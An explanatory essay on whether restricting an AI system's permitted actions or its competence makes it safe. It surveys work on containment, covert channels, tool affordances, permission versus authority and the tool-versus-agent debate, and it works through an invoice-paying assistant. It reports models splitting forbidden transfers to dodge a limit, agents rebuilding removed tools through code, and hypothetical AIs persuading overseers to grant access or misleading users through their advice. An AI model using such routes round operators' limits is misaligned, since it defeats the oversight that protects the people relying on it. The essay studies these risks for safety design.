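# Limiting an AI system's actions or limiting its competence: which makes it safe

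## Two views of what keeps an AI system safe

Developers and operators of AI systems usually limit what those systems may do. For example, a company may let a model write text but not send e-mail, or read a database but not change it. Computer security has relied on such limits for half a century, but researchers disagree about how much they protect people when a system is highly capable. Some argue that what a system can do depends on its skill, its behavioural tendencies and the resources within its reach, and that a short list of permitted actions protects people only while the system is too weak to find a way round it. Others argue that narrow interfaces and bounded tasks lower the risk even from very capable systems, because they remove ways that harm could occur.

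Suppose a bank deploys one language model, a program that has learned to respond in text from a large body of text, in three ways. In a chat window, the model only answers customers' questions in writing. In the payments office, the bank connects it to a few fixed tools, small programs that look up a balance or make a transfer when the model outputs a correctly formed request. In the engineering department, the bank gives it a command line on a networked machine, where it can write and run any code. The model is the same in all three, yet few people would call the arrangements equally safe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that identical models can carry different risks, because being able to describe an action in text is different from being able to perform it. What changed in the model's safety, and why?

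Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured how models' behavior changes when they move from a chat window to a fixed set of tools. They simulated a bank ledger with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums to get around it. Two models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same prompts and rules with and without a transfer tool, in 1,500 runs. In one example, a model asked to transfer $2,000 replied that the sum exceeded the limit when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had them. When the prompt presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 85% of runs with tools, and Mistral in 76%. On plain requests, the rates were 63% for Llama and zero for Mistral.

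A model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so part of this contrast follows from the design. The informative part is the gap between what a model wrote and what it did, although Mistral also recommended breaking rules in up to 18% of its text-only answers in some categories. Both models were old by 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer ones. A further condition, in which the simulated bank blocked forbidden transfers, is more relevant to the dispute. Llama still attempted them in 82% of the scenarios that required arithmetic, so the block stopped the transfers without changing the model's tendency to attempt them.

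Restricting an agent's tools may limit it very little if it can still run code. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, which let a model issue commands, read the results and continue. Each agent worked with its full set of tools, with a command shell and read-only browsing, or with a single tool that executes code. Success rates on the programming tasks differed by less than three percentage points across these setups. Most of the missing tools had shell equivalents, so the agent could rebuild them in a line or two of code. The experiment measured performance, not safety, but it shows that a coding agent can lose nearly all its tools and keep almost all its power over a codebase. The bank's model, by comparison, gained a new power over money from one added transfer tool, so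 the number of tools can be a poor guide to what a system can do.

### The terms of the dispute

Someone who looks after a house while its owners are away supplies an everyday example of each term.

A system's *action space* is the set of actions its operators offer it, such as answering in text, calling a listed tool or running code. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) uses the phrase this way for the external operations a security agent can invoke, with examples ranging from searching code to direct command-level access. The house-sitter's action space is the list of chores on the fridge: feed the cat, water the plants, take in the post.

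*Competence* is how well a system can turn its actions and resources into results; many authors call this "capability". A house sitter who can mend a burst pipe with what is in the garage is more competent than one who can only phone a plumber. *Goals* are what a system's behaviour tends towards, including its readiness to cross a limit. The word doesn't imply that the system has wishes or consciousness, and some authors prefer "propensity". Two equally competent sitters may differ in whether they would open a private drawer.

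An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity in a system's surroundings that lets it affect the world, as the car in the garage does for the sitter. A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance in a stated way, such as the owners' agreement that the sitter may drive the car only to the vet. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a social media site. A system may be able to open the site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. A permission also needs something to enforce it, because the sitter is physically able to drive the car elsewhere.

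*Environment-side resources* are the credentials, network access, money, computing power and human help outside the model. A credential is a password, key or token that makes another system accept a request. In the house analogy, these resources include the spare keys, the cash in the kitchen drawer and a neighbour who would lend a ladder.

### From capability to effect

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the most careful account of how these things fit together. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released the paper in November 2023. The paper traces a causal chain backwards from the effects of AI systems on the world. Read forwards, the chain begins with governance, which shapes how developers design training, security and deployment. Computing power and data feed the learning process, which produces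 the system's internal structure, and that structure determines its capabilities and propensities. These combine with the affordances available to the system to produce its behaviour, which affects the world.

Sharkey and colleagues divide capability into three nested sets. *Absolute* capabilities are everything a system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. *Contextual* capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. *Reachable* capabilities include the contextual ones and whatever the system could do with further affordances it could obtain from its present position. A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but not the contextual capability. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web has a reachable capability to add them, because it could find an online calculator.

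In these terms, the bank's three deployments have the same absolute capabilities but very different contextual ones. New affordances increase a system's contextual capabilities without changing its absolute capabilities. An operator can therefore limit a powerful system's risk by choosing what to connect to it, but Sharkey and colleagues see a complication for the most capable systems. They imagine a dangerous system that can interact with the world only through a terminal where researchers talk to it. With enough skill, it might manipulate them into granting internet access, so its reachable capabilities would be large even while its contextual capabilities were small. They add that very capable systems are more likely to be targets for theft and to be able to copy themselves out, so high capability and wide affordances may tend to occur together. The terminal case is a thought experiment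 that rests on an assumption about persuasion, and the paper does not measure how much skill such an escape would take.

Sharkey and colleagues count interfaces such as code interpreters among the affordances, but separating the tools a system is offered from the resources around it makes the dispute easier to follow. Suppose the bank deletes the e-mail tool from its code-running agent but leaves the mail password and an open network connection on the machine. The agent can still send mail by writing a few lines of code. If the bank instead keeps the tool and withdraws the password, the mail server will reject the agent's requests.

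### From confinement to coding agents

The worry that a program will find ways around its restrictions that its operator did not foresee is older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be certain that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and listed the possible leaks. Some were obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read. Less obviously, the program could encode information in the bill for its services, or vary its use of the processor so that another program could read a message from the speed of the machine. The last kind is a *covert channel*, a path that nobody intended for communication.

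Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson called this total isolation "quite impractical". He argued instead for finding and blocking each channel, though he conceded that no rigorous method was likely to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a covert channel completely takes too many resources, the customer can limit how much information it carries. Both sides of the present dispute can find support here, because the system had more channels than anyone had listed, and a partial limit still had definite value.

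Lampson's untrusted program leaked because its author had built it to leak. Later writers asked what would happen if the program could look for ways out itself. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even with that restriction. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considered how to test an artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, before anyone knows what it can do or how it tends to behave. It proposed several overlapping layers of protection, with alarms that would let the developers shut the system down during an attempt to break out.

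Companies then began giving AI systems wider access. By 2026, coding agents such as those Yang and colleagues tested came with a command shell as standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common, in an ecosystem that generally lacks standard safety practices. Incidents followed, including cases reported in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) where agents crossed the boundaries of their test environments.

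### The two views

According to the *competence-and-resources view*, what an AI system can do depends on its competence, its goals and the resources in its environment, not on the list of actions it is offered. The argument is that an action matters for what it sets off. A sentence can lead a person to open a door, and a harmless-looking command can exploit a flaw in the software that receives it. A more competent system can find and use more of these indirect routes, and designers cannot list them all in advance. Where a short list of actions seemed to keep a system safe, the explanation on this view is that the system lacked the skill to use the indirect routes, showed no tendency to use them, or had nothing valuable within reach. Lasting safety therefore has to come from those three factors.

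Babcock and colleagues give an example that doesn't require advanced AI. A *Super Mario* player's action space consists of button presses on a controller. As human players learned more about the machine, they found sequences of presses, using the same buttons, that exploit bugs in the game and make the console execute arbitrary code.

This version of the view combines arguments from several authors, few of whom hold all of it. Roman Yampolskiy comes close in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which concludes that powerful AI systems are uncontainable and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". But Yampolskiy and two co-authors also proposed the layered container of 2016, and their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) expects cybersecurity tools to reduce the risk of escapes substantially. Sharkey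 and colleagues are concerned about the single terminal but still recommend guardrails on affordances. Most of these authors think that limits on action are useful but that nobody should rely on them alone.

On the *bounded-interface view*, narrow interfaces and bounded tasks reduce risk even for highly competent systems. The view draws on Holden Karnofsky's case for tool AI, which displays options and leaves every action to people, and on Eric Drexler's account of AI services that deliver bounded results with bounded resources. A system can cause harm only if there is a path from its output to the world. An interface that closes most paths leaves fewer for an attacker or a faulty system to use, and people can watch those few more closely. The argument does not require a perfect interface. Operators can also impose the limit from outside the model, without first establishing what the model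 is capable of or inclined to do. Stix and colleagues regard this as the main practical advantage, since researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would lead to a loss of control, or at what level.

Both views treat a stolen password as dangerous, and many bounded interfaces work by withholding credentials or network access. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of read-only access to a database, which prevents the system from modifying the database directly but leaves other routes open if people act on the output or if it passes to a system with wider permissions. An advocate of either view could accept that description. The two views differ on whether a highly competent system could do nearly as much through the remaining routes as through the ones the operator closed.

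### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the argument about limits runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

Experiments can test whether a limit reduces harm now, and the answer depends heavily on where the limit sits. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports results for models that reach their tools through a common connection standard. When tools were forbidden only in the written instructions, models made unauthorised calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the allowed tools in the instructions lowered the range to between 4% and 37%. When a separate program removed the forbidden tools before the model could see them, the rate was zero. That zero is almost guaranteed by the design, and it leaves out any harm done through the remaining tools. Still, the results show that an instruction to the model and a barrier outside it are different kinds of limit, so evidence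 that models ignore instructions is not evidence against barriers.

It is harder to test whether the limit will last as systems improve, because those systems do not yet exist. Stix and colleagues expect restrictions on affordances and permissions to reduce risk today and in the near future. They doubt this will continue, because more advanced systems may persuade people to grant wider access or get past the barriers in ways nobody can now foresee. They base this forecast on trends and plausible mechanisms and give no numerical estimate. The forecast could still be right even if a barrier has a high success rate against current models, but it is no reason to remove the barrier in the meantime.

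Even a technically perfect barrier can fail if competitors abandon it, and whether they keep it depends on its burden and their incentives. Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by the burden they place on developers. A *light* measure is about as burdensome as adopting a software library, a *medium* one requires noticeable compromises, and a *heavy* one severely hinders the work. Their example of a heavy measure restricts a system's output to a small number of multiple-choice questions. They considered it effective against a system that might talk its way out, but expected it to severely reduce the system's usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pressure on deployers, who may cut back on limits to access and permissions when these are costly or slow to develop. Stix and colleagues go further and think it implausible that society will keep such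 limits in place, given the economic and strategic rewards of relaxing them.

Limits that cost little are easier to keep, but a low cost can be a sign that a limit restricts the system very little. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, restricting Claude Code to its single code-executing tool cut the cost of computation tasks by about a quarter. A company under competitive pressure would have good reason to keep that restriction, but the agent could still run any program it wrote.

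## What a system is offered and what it can bring about

To find out what a restriction achieves, an operator has to compare what an AI system could bring about before and after it. The operator can't learn this from a list of the actions the system is offered.

Computer security has long distinguished permission from authority. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, defines permission as what a program may do directly to the things it has access to, and authority as all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a file of user accounts, but Bob does not. If the system lets Alice send Bob messages, and she copies the file's text to him, Bob has the authority to read it without the permission. Karp gives another example in an online exchange (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026), in which a service updates a database whenever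 someone calls it. Anyone with permission to call the service has the authority to make that update.

A system may be able to bring about far more than it is offered. The card game Solitaire needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. But Miller and Shapiro point out that on the common operating systems of the time, it ran with all of its user's authority, so it could also search the user's e-mail.

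### Defining reach

Let A be the set of actions that operators offer a system, E its surroundings and T a length of time. E includes the computers, credentials, money and people around the system, and the ways they respond to what it does. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next action from what the system has observed so far. The reachable outcomes can then be defined as follows:

R(A, E, T) is the set of outcomes that at least one strategy, using only actions in A, would bring about in E within time T with at least 90% probability.

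An outcome is any fact about the world that someone might care about, such as "$500 has left the account". The 90% probability threshold keeps lucky guesses out of R. Typing random characters might produce the bank's password, but the chance is far below 90%. The threshold is arbitrary, and an operator would choose a much lower one for a catastrophic outcome.

R describes what a perfect player could do with the actions on offer. A real system usually manages less, so a smaller set is needed for what it can do reliably:

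R_c(A, E, T) is the set of outcomes that a system of competence c would bring about in E within time T, with the same probability, using only actions in A, if someone set it the task of doing so.

Every outcome in R_c is also in R, because the system's own way of working is one of the possible strategies. A system's goals don't affect either set, but they do affect which of the outcomes within its reach it pursues.

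R is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities, since a strategy may acquire a new resource and then use it. But their term covers behaviours, while R covers outcomes and has a deadline. Sharkey and colleagues also treat the instructions and reference material that developers supply as part of the system. A model with no hacking skills of its own might gain some from a software manual in its instructions. On their approach, the manual raises c but does not change E.

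Nobody can work out R exactly for a machine connected to the internet. Miller and Shapiro have the same difficulty with authority. They cannot generally predict whether Bob will gain access to a file, but a cautious estimate can give a reliable "no" or "maybe". The estimate assumes the worst about every program's behavior, and knowing how some programs actually behave makes it more precise. A "no" is valuable to an operator because it holds however competent the system is. But it covers only the connections in the model, and Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, the unintended paths that worried Lampson.

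### Three consequences

Removing an action cannot enlarge R as long as E stays the same, because any strategy that uses only the shorter list of actions was already available with the longer one. If a company deletes a payment tool but gives the system a bank password to make up for it, E changes and R may well grow.

R_c can shrink as the list of actions grows, because a longer list can confuse a system of limited competence. OpenAI gave an internal data-analysis agent its full set of tools and found that the overlaps between them caused problems. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, report that the company restricted and merged some of the tools to make the agent more reliable. Removing actions can therefore increase what a system does reliably, even though it cannot increase what is possible in principle.

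Removing an action may also leave R unchanged, if a remaining action can have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. An operator could delete 98 of the 99 equivalent actions and the agent could still reach both states. Deleting the one action that leads to the other state would halve the number of states it can reach. The replacement also has to work within T. If a system needs an hour to rebuild a deleted tool, the deletion reduces what it can bring about in the next ten minutes.

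Finally, removing a resource from E can shrink R while A stays the same. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured the *empowerment* of a language model moving around a five-by-five grid. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions influence the later states of its surroundings. When immovable boxes shut the model in, it could only go back and forth between two squares, and its empowerment was very low. Its empowerment was higher when there was an open route between the boxes, and higher still when the model could push them. So E contains obstacles as well as resources, and removing an obstacle enlarges R.

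Companies face a similar choice when they connect an agent to their data. Anthropic's *Self-service data analytics in Slack* describes an assistant that queries a company database through its own account, so anyone in the chat channel can ask about whatever that account can read. OpenAI's agent can query only the tables that the employee asking the question already has permission to use. Both agents run queries to answer employees' questions, but the account used for the query determines what data the agent can retrieve. Either company could reduce its agent's reach by narrowing that account's permissions, without removing a tool.

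### An assistant that handles invoices

Suppose a furniture maker has $80,000 in its bank account and 40 approved suppliers, and wants an AI assistant to handle the suppliers' invoices. The company considers four set-ups and asks how much money the assistant could move in a day under each one without a further human decision.

The assistant reads invoices and drafts payments, which a clerk then makes at the bank. The assistant cannot move money itself, but a false draft may still cost the company money if the clerk acts on it.

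*Fixed tools.* The assistant has three tools. One reads an invoice, one looks up a supplier and one pays an approved supplier up to $500. The payment program runs on a separate machine, which holds the bank credential, and it sends money only to the account number the company has stored for that supplier. The $500 limit doesn't cap the total, because 160 payments of $500 would empty the account, and software could make them within minutes. Yu and colleagues saw this pattern when a model split a forbidden $2,000 transfer into two. If the payment program also pays each supplier at most once a day, the assistant can move at most $20,000 a day, which is $500 to each of the 40 suppliers, and all of it goes to firms the company knows.

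*Connected command line.* The assistant can run any command on a machine that holds the bank credential and has a network connection to the bank. It could write its own payment program, with no $500 limit and no list of suppliers, and send the whole $80,000 to any account that the bank will pay. A daily limit set by the bank would still apply, because that limit is part of E.

*Isolated command line.* The assistant can run the same commands, but the machine holds no bank credential and cannot make outbound network connections. Staff copy invoices onto it and read the results on its screen. The assistant could write the same payment program, but the program could not connect to the bank or log in.

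| Set-up | Actions offered | Bank access | Most money moved in a day without a further human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Writing text | None | $0 |
| Fixed tools | Three tools | Through the payment program only | $20,000 |
| Connected command line | Any command | Credential and network connection | $80,000 |
| Isolated command line | Any command | None | $0 |

The isolated command line offers far more actions than the fixed tools, but an assistant using it can move $20,000 less than one using the fixed tools. With 40 suppliers and 50,000 possible amounts between one cent and $500, the payment tool accepts two million different requests. A command line limited to 20 characters, chosen from the 95 on a standard English keyboard, would accept more than 10^39 different lines, though most would be meaningless.

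This result depends on which outcomes the company counts. The assistant with the isolated command line can arrange the files on its machine in countless ways, so it can reach more states in total than the assistant with three tools. It could also delete every invoice on that machine, which the fixed tools cannot do. If the company worried more about losing records than losing money, it might reverse the ranking. Empowerment is limited as a measure of safety for the same reason. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of different states an agent can reach, so rearranging a folder counts as much as emptying a bank account.

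Competence matters much more with the connected command line than with the fixed tools. With the fixed tools, any model that can fill in a form correctly can move close to $20,000, and a far more competent model can move no more unless it finds a flaw in the payment program. With the command line, a weak model might fail to find the credential or to write a request that the bank accepts, while a strong one could move everything. Upgrading to a better model would therefore barely change R_c with the fixed tools, but could raise it from nothing to $80,000 with the command line.

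The set-ups also differ in how much damage an honest mistake can do. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, identify wrong parameters, such as the wrong account for a transfer, as the most common failure when agents carry out an otherwise reasonable plan. The assistant with fixed tools can pick the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, but it never enters an account number. An assistant with the connected command line could get one digit wrong and send the company's money to a stranger.

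The zero for the isolated command line is correct only if the isolation is real. If someone forgets to disable a network connection, or if the clerk starts uploading the assistant's payment files to the bank without reading them, the assistant could move the money again. The average loss from each set-up also depends on how often things go wrong.

### The substitution argument

Supporters of the competence-and-resources view can use these ideas to argue that lists of permitted actions never protected anyone. The argument has three premises:

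1. Useful work needs general actions, such as running code.
2. A general action can stand in for most of the actions that an operator removes.
3. A competent system finds the substitution.

If all three are true, a list that leaves a system useful constrains it very little, and any safety people credited to the list came from somewhere else.

The claim that useful work needs general actions is well supported. Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, observe that an agent that can write and run a script can solve a broader class of problems than one with a fixed set of tools. They add that even a customer support agent may write its own database queries. OpenAI offers developers a ready-made command shell tool and warns them always to run it in a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a narrower form of access. In the company's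 chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container that has no access to the user's own files. This keeps the possible damage small but also limits what Claude can do.

For routine work such as paying small invoices, the furniture maker can use three fixed tools, and a command line would add risk without improving the payments. Ubl and Arora themselves recommend that developers make tools as narrow as possible. Even an assistant that can run general commands doesn't need access to every system. With the isolated command line, it could still check thousands of invoices for duplicates and arithmetic errors, and leave the payments to someone else. So the premise is sound for open-ended work such as fixing software or analysing data, but many jobs need much less.

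The claim about substitution clearly holds for a command line with the right resources around it. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents did almost as well with one code-executing tool as with a full set. Filters on individual commands face a related problem, because different commands can often change the same file. In its documentation, Anthropic describes one approval step as a permission gate, not a sandbox, and refers developers to filesystem controls if they want to restrict what an agent can write.

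Substitution fails when every remaining action is narrow. If the furniture maker removes the payment tool and keeps the other two, the assistant can still read invoices and look up suppliers, but it can't make payments. Some tools are broader than they look. Ubl and Arora compare two designs for an agent that is helping one customer. If the tool accepts a customer number, someone who manipulates the agent could make it request another customer's records. If the developers tie the tool to the current customer's data, the agent can't use it to request anyone else's. Either design adds one tool to the list, but the first may expose every customer's records instead of just one customer's.

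Miller and Shapiro find the same contrast in two commands that copy a file on a Unix computer. The command "cp" receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it needs the right to open any file that the user might name. With "cat", the user's shell can open both files first and hand over only those two, so "cat" could make the same copy without access to anything else. Ordinary Unix systems gave both programs all of the user's authority, so the narrower design gave no protection until someone enforced it.

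A general action also fails as a substitute when it lacks a resource it needs. The assistant with the isolated command line can write a perfect copy of the payment tool but can't pay anyone with it, because it has neither the credential nor the connection. Withholding them protects the money in that case, which supports half of the competence-and-resources view. With the fixed tools, though, the credential is used every day, and the money beyond $20,000 is safe because the payment program accepts only a few kinds of request.

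Whether a system finds the substitution depends on its competence, as the third premise implies. Suppose taking money with the connected command line requires five steps, from finding the credential to getting the bank to accept the request. If the steps are independent and the system gets one attempt, an 80% success rate at each step gives it about a 33% chance of completing all five. A 98% success rate gives it about a 90% chance, which is enough to bring the outcome into R_c. A fairly modest gain in reliability can therefore make a restriction that usually works fail most of the time.

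Song and colleagues measured a similar gap between what was possible and what models managed. As they added boxes to a small grid or disks to the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between rods), the models' empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum. The models they tested on these games included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are weak by 2026 standards, so newer models would probably close much of that gap. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

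The argument against lists therefore holds when a list includes a general action, the machine has valuable resources, and the system is competent enough to use them. Many coding agents now meet these conditions. A list can still restrain a weak system even when there is a way around it, although that protection shrinks as the system improves. A list of only narrow actions can restrain a strong system too, as long as the programs behind those actions work as designed.

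### Vercel's data agent

Vercel, which published Ubl and Arora's article, also provides a real case of an agent gaining reach with fewer tools. Its data agent, d0, answers employees' questions in the chat program Slack. Engineers had been writing a separate function for each business metric. Vercel then removed 80% of the agent's tools and let it query the company data warehouse directly through a read-only schema.

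In Vercel's *OSS Data Analyst Agent*, a public reference version of the design, the agent gets a command line in a sandbox containing files that describe the data, including the tables, their columns and the links between them. It searches these files with ordinary commands and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A separate tool then runs the query.

The agent's reach increased because of the general SQL query that Vercel put in place of the old functions. Suppose those functions returned monthly revenue and the number of active customers. No combination of the two would produce a list of customers who left after a price rise, but a single SQL query could if the tables recorded the dates. Removing the old functions did not contribute to the increase, since removing an action never enlarges R. Vercel says the redesign also made the agent more accurate, which fits OpenAI's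 experience with overlapping tools, though Vercel sells the software it used and has an interest in the result.

The agent gained only read access to the schema, so no SQL it wrote could alter a record there. Vercel's *eve Data Analyst*, a newer template for the same kind of agent, builds more limits into the agent's environment. Its sandbox blocks outbound network access, and its database account can only read. The software runs each query as a single read command with a time limit, and holds expensive queries until the person who asked approves them. This setup is close to the furniture maker's isolated command line, with the addition of limited access to a database. The database's own permissions determine which tables the agent can read, however it phrases its queries.

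## Systems that only give advice

An operator can restrict an AI system to giving advice. The system answers questions or draws up plans, and people decide whether to act on them. For example, the furniture maker's assistant drafts payments, and the clerk decides whether to make them. On the bounded-interface view, this is among the safest ways to use a very competent system, because nothing happens unless a person acts. Critics reply that the system's advice can still affect the world if people follow it.

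### Karnofsky's argument for tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a research group that hoped to build "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people. One of his complaints was that the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. The group's director, Luke Muehlhauser, thought this complaint was mistaken but conceded that the group had not clearly answered it in writing.

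*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts Karnofsky's example of Google Maps. The program scores several routes for distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it has no reason to trick him into taking one.

A tool and an agent, as he defined them, begin with the same calculation. From a fixed set of data, the program works out which action would give the highest value of some measure, such as the shortest journey. A tool then displays that action, with its likely effects and the best alternatives. An agent carries it out. Karnofsky concluded that a very general AI could be "extraordinarily useful" as a tool and far safer than the same AI running as an agent. The conclusion needs three premises:

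1. Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, and leave the execution out.
2. Without an instruction to bring anything about, the program has no drive to mislead its user.
3. The user can judge the output well enough to reject a bad plan.

Karnofsky supported the first premise by pointing out that nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He also had an intuition, in which he was "not highly confident", that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking one. The second premise distinguishes his tool from the "Oracle AI" that other writers had pictured as an agent locked in a box. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He hardly argued for the third premise, which is implicit in his picture of a user who can consider a result and then use or discard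 it.

Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that programmers could choose the data in advance or allow a short list of safe queries. If the tool needed more data, it could display a proposal for collecting it, and people could review its proposals less strictly once they had seen that it worked.

### What remains when execution is left out

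In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, accepted that a program could stop after displaying a plan. He thought the danger lay earlier, in the search for a plan that scores well.

Google Maps uses search shortcuts instead of checking every possible route, and a fast shortcut may return a route slightly longer than the best one. The route it returns depends on the shortcut. On much harder problems, any program will find one of many plans that score well rather than the single best one, and which plan it finds will depend partly on features of the search that nobody thought of as goals.

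A plan can score highly and still do harm that the scoring doesn't measure. If a town asks for the cheapest way to stop its river flooding, the program might find a plan that drains the marsh feeding the town's wells. That plan is harmful whether a robot or a construction firm carries it out. Yudkowsky therefore expected people building a tool to face much the same problems as people building an agent. Both need a program that represents what the user wants, predicts what a plan would do and searches among plans. The tool also has to explain the result. Nobody had specified how any of these parts would work, and he called the instruction to make suggestions without doing anything "just more English".

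The argument shows that a plan doesn't become good because a program only displays it, but displaying it does give people a chance to stop it. Someone in the town may know about the wells and object, whereas an agent might already have started digging. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about what a person's approval adds, and how much, but hadn't made much progress on stating it precisely. So his reply doesn't refute the first premise and depends mostly on the third.

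Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argued that the separation between tools and agents may not last. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan wants it to use the available resources well, and the tool itself is one of those resources. If the tool is highly intelligent, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to keep coming back for advice and always follow it.

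Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one about other kinds of AI. A commenter on his post observed that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu. The program searches only among routes, so it could not find a plan to become an agent. The argument applies to a tool that searches over everything its owner could do. Armstrong replied to critics that he could easily construct a toy case in which the top plan turns the tool into an agent, but that it was an open question how far the case generalises.

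Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from gradually making a tool more like an agent when each change seemed a good idea at the time. Even without a hidden plan, long tasks create pressure to make these changes, because nobody can write out every step beforehand, just as a chess program can't list all its moves before the game. The user has to return to the tool for the next instruction after each development, and soon has an obvious reason to automate that step.

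### Misleading advice and the person who reads it

A tool could mislead people even without a drive to mislead, which is the subject of Karnofsky's second premise. A program that displays a plan must choose among many possible explanations, and Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use. If it selects explanations for accuracy, it may produce one that makes itself come true. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost. If the program instead selects explanations that lead to good outcomes, it may give the patient a false one that happens to have good effects. Scoring explanations by the user's happiness would create pressure to persuade the user to take drugs.

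Armstrong (2012) argued in *Tools versus agents* that the central problem is how the tool summarises its plans. A real plan would usually look like a list of e-mails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type, and would rarely say "kill all humans". The reader would therefore depend on the tool's own account of where these steps led. People could not train the tool to summarise such plans by comparing its summaries, because they would not know what the plans really did. They could train it on small problems, but with no guarantee that the skill would carry over.

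Armstrong judged a tool slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much". If a plan consisted of killing people one at a time, an agent could simply start. People following a tool's advice would stop after the first victim or two, so the plan would fail, and a tool looking for effective plans would not propose it. The tool could still propose plans that people would never want to stop, or would want to stop only when it was too late, and these would include merely seductive plans as well as excellent ones.

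People can judge some kinds of output more easily than others. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but its reasons were a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky gives the example of a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a protein to cure cancer. No reader could confirm this by looking at the sequence, but a laboratory can make the protein and test it in cells before giving it to anyone. A small program can check a proof written in a formal language, however strangely another program found it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) recommends making systems of this kind, which answer only mathematical questions, robust in their own right. Nobody can test a tax reform or a war plan in the same way, so the reader has to rely much more on the adviser's account.

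Reading a system's advice carefully also takes effort, and people tend to stop doing it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern's essay is mainly about whether anyone will keep using tools when agents are available. Its economic argument and its argument about intelligence both challenge Karnofsky's claim that a tool would be extraordinarily useful.

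The economic argument for removing human approval gets stronger as programs get faster. Suppose a program needs nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs one minute to approve it. Removing the approval saves a tenth of the time. If engineers make the program a hundred times faster, it needs 5.4 seconds, and the approval takes up more than 90% of the total time. Removing it would then make the whole process about twelve times faster.

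The person taking the advice may also stop adding anything to the decision. In "advanced chess", people play in teams with chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, the humans mostly picked among suggested moves. Gwern reports that from around 2007, human errors as trivial as clicking the wrong square increasingly decided games.

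Drexler expects this pressure to be strong in fast work such as financial trading and missile defence. He thinks it is much weaker in strategic decisions, where people have time to choose and a program able to make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options. Gwern would answer that buyers want results rather than advice, just as someone with a self-driving car wants it to drive rather than give directions.

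The argument about intelligence is less familiar. A program that can choose what to look at, what to compute and which data to collect will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of data. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it tests random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. If it can choose each temperature based on the previous results, it can halve the range every time and finish in about ten. Gwern cites the general result that, for simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

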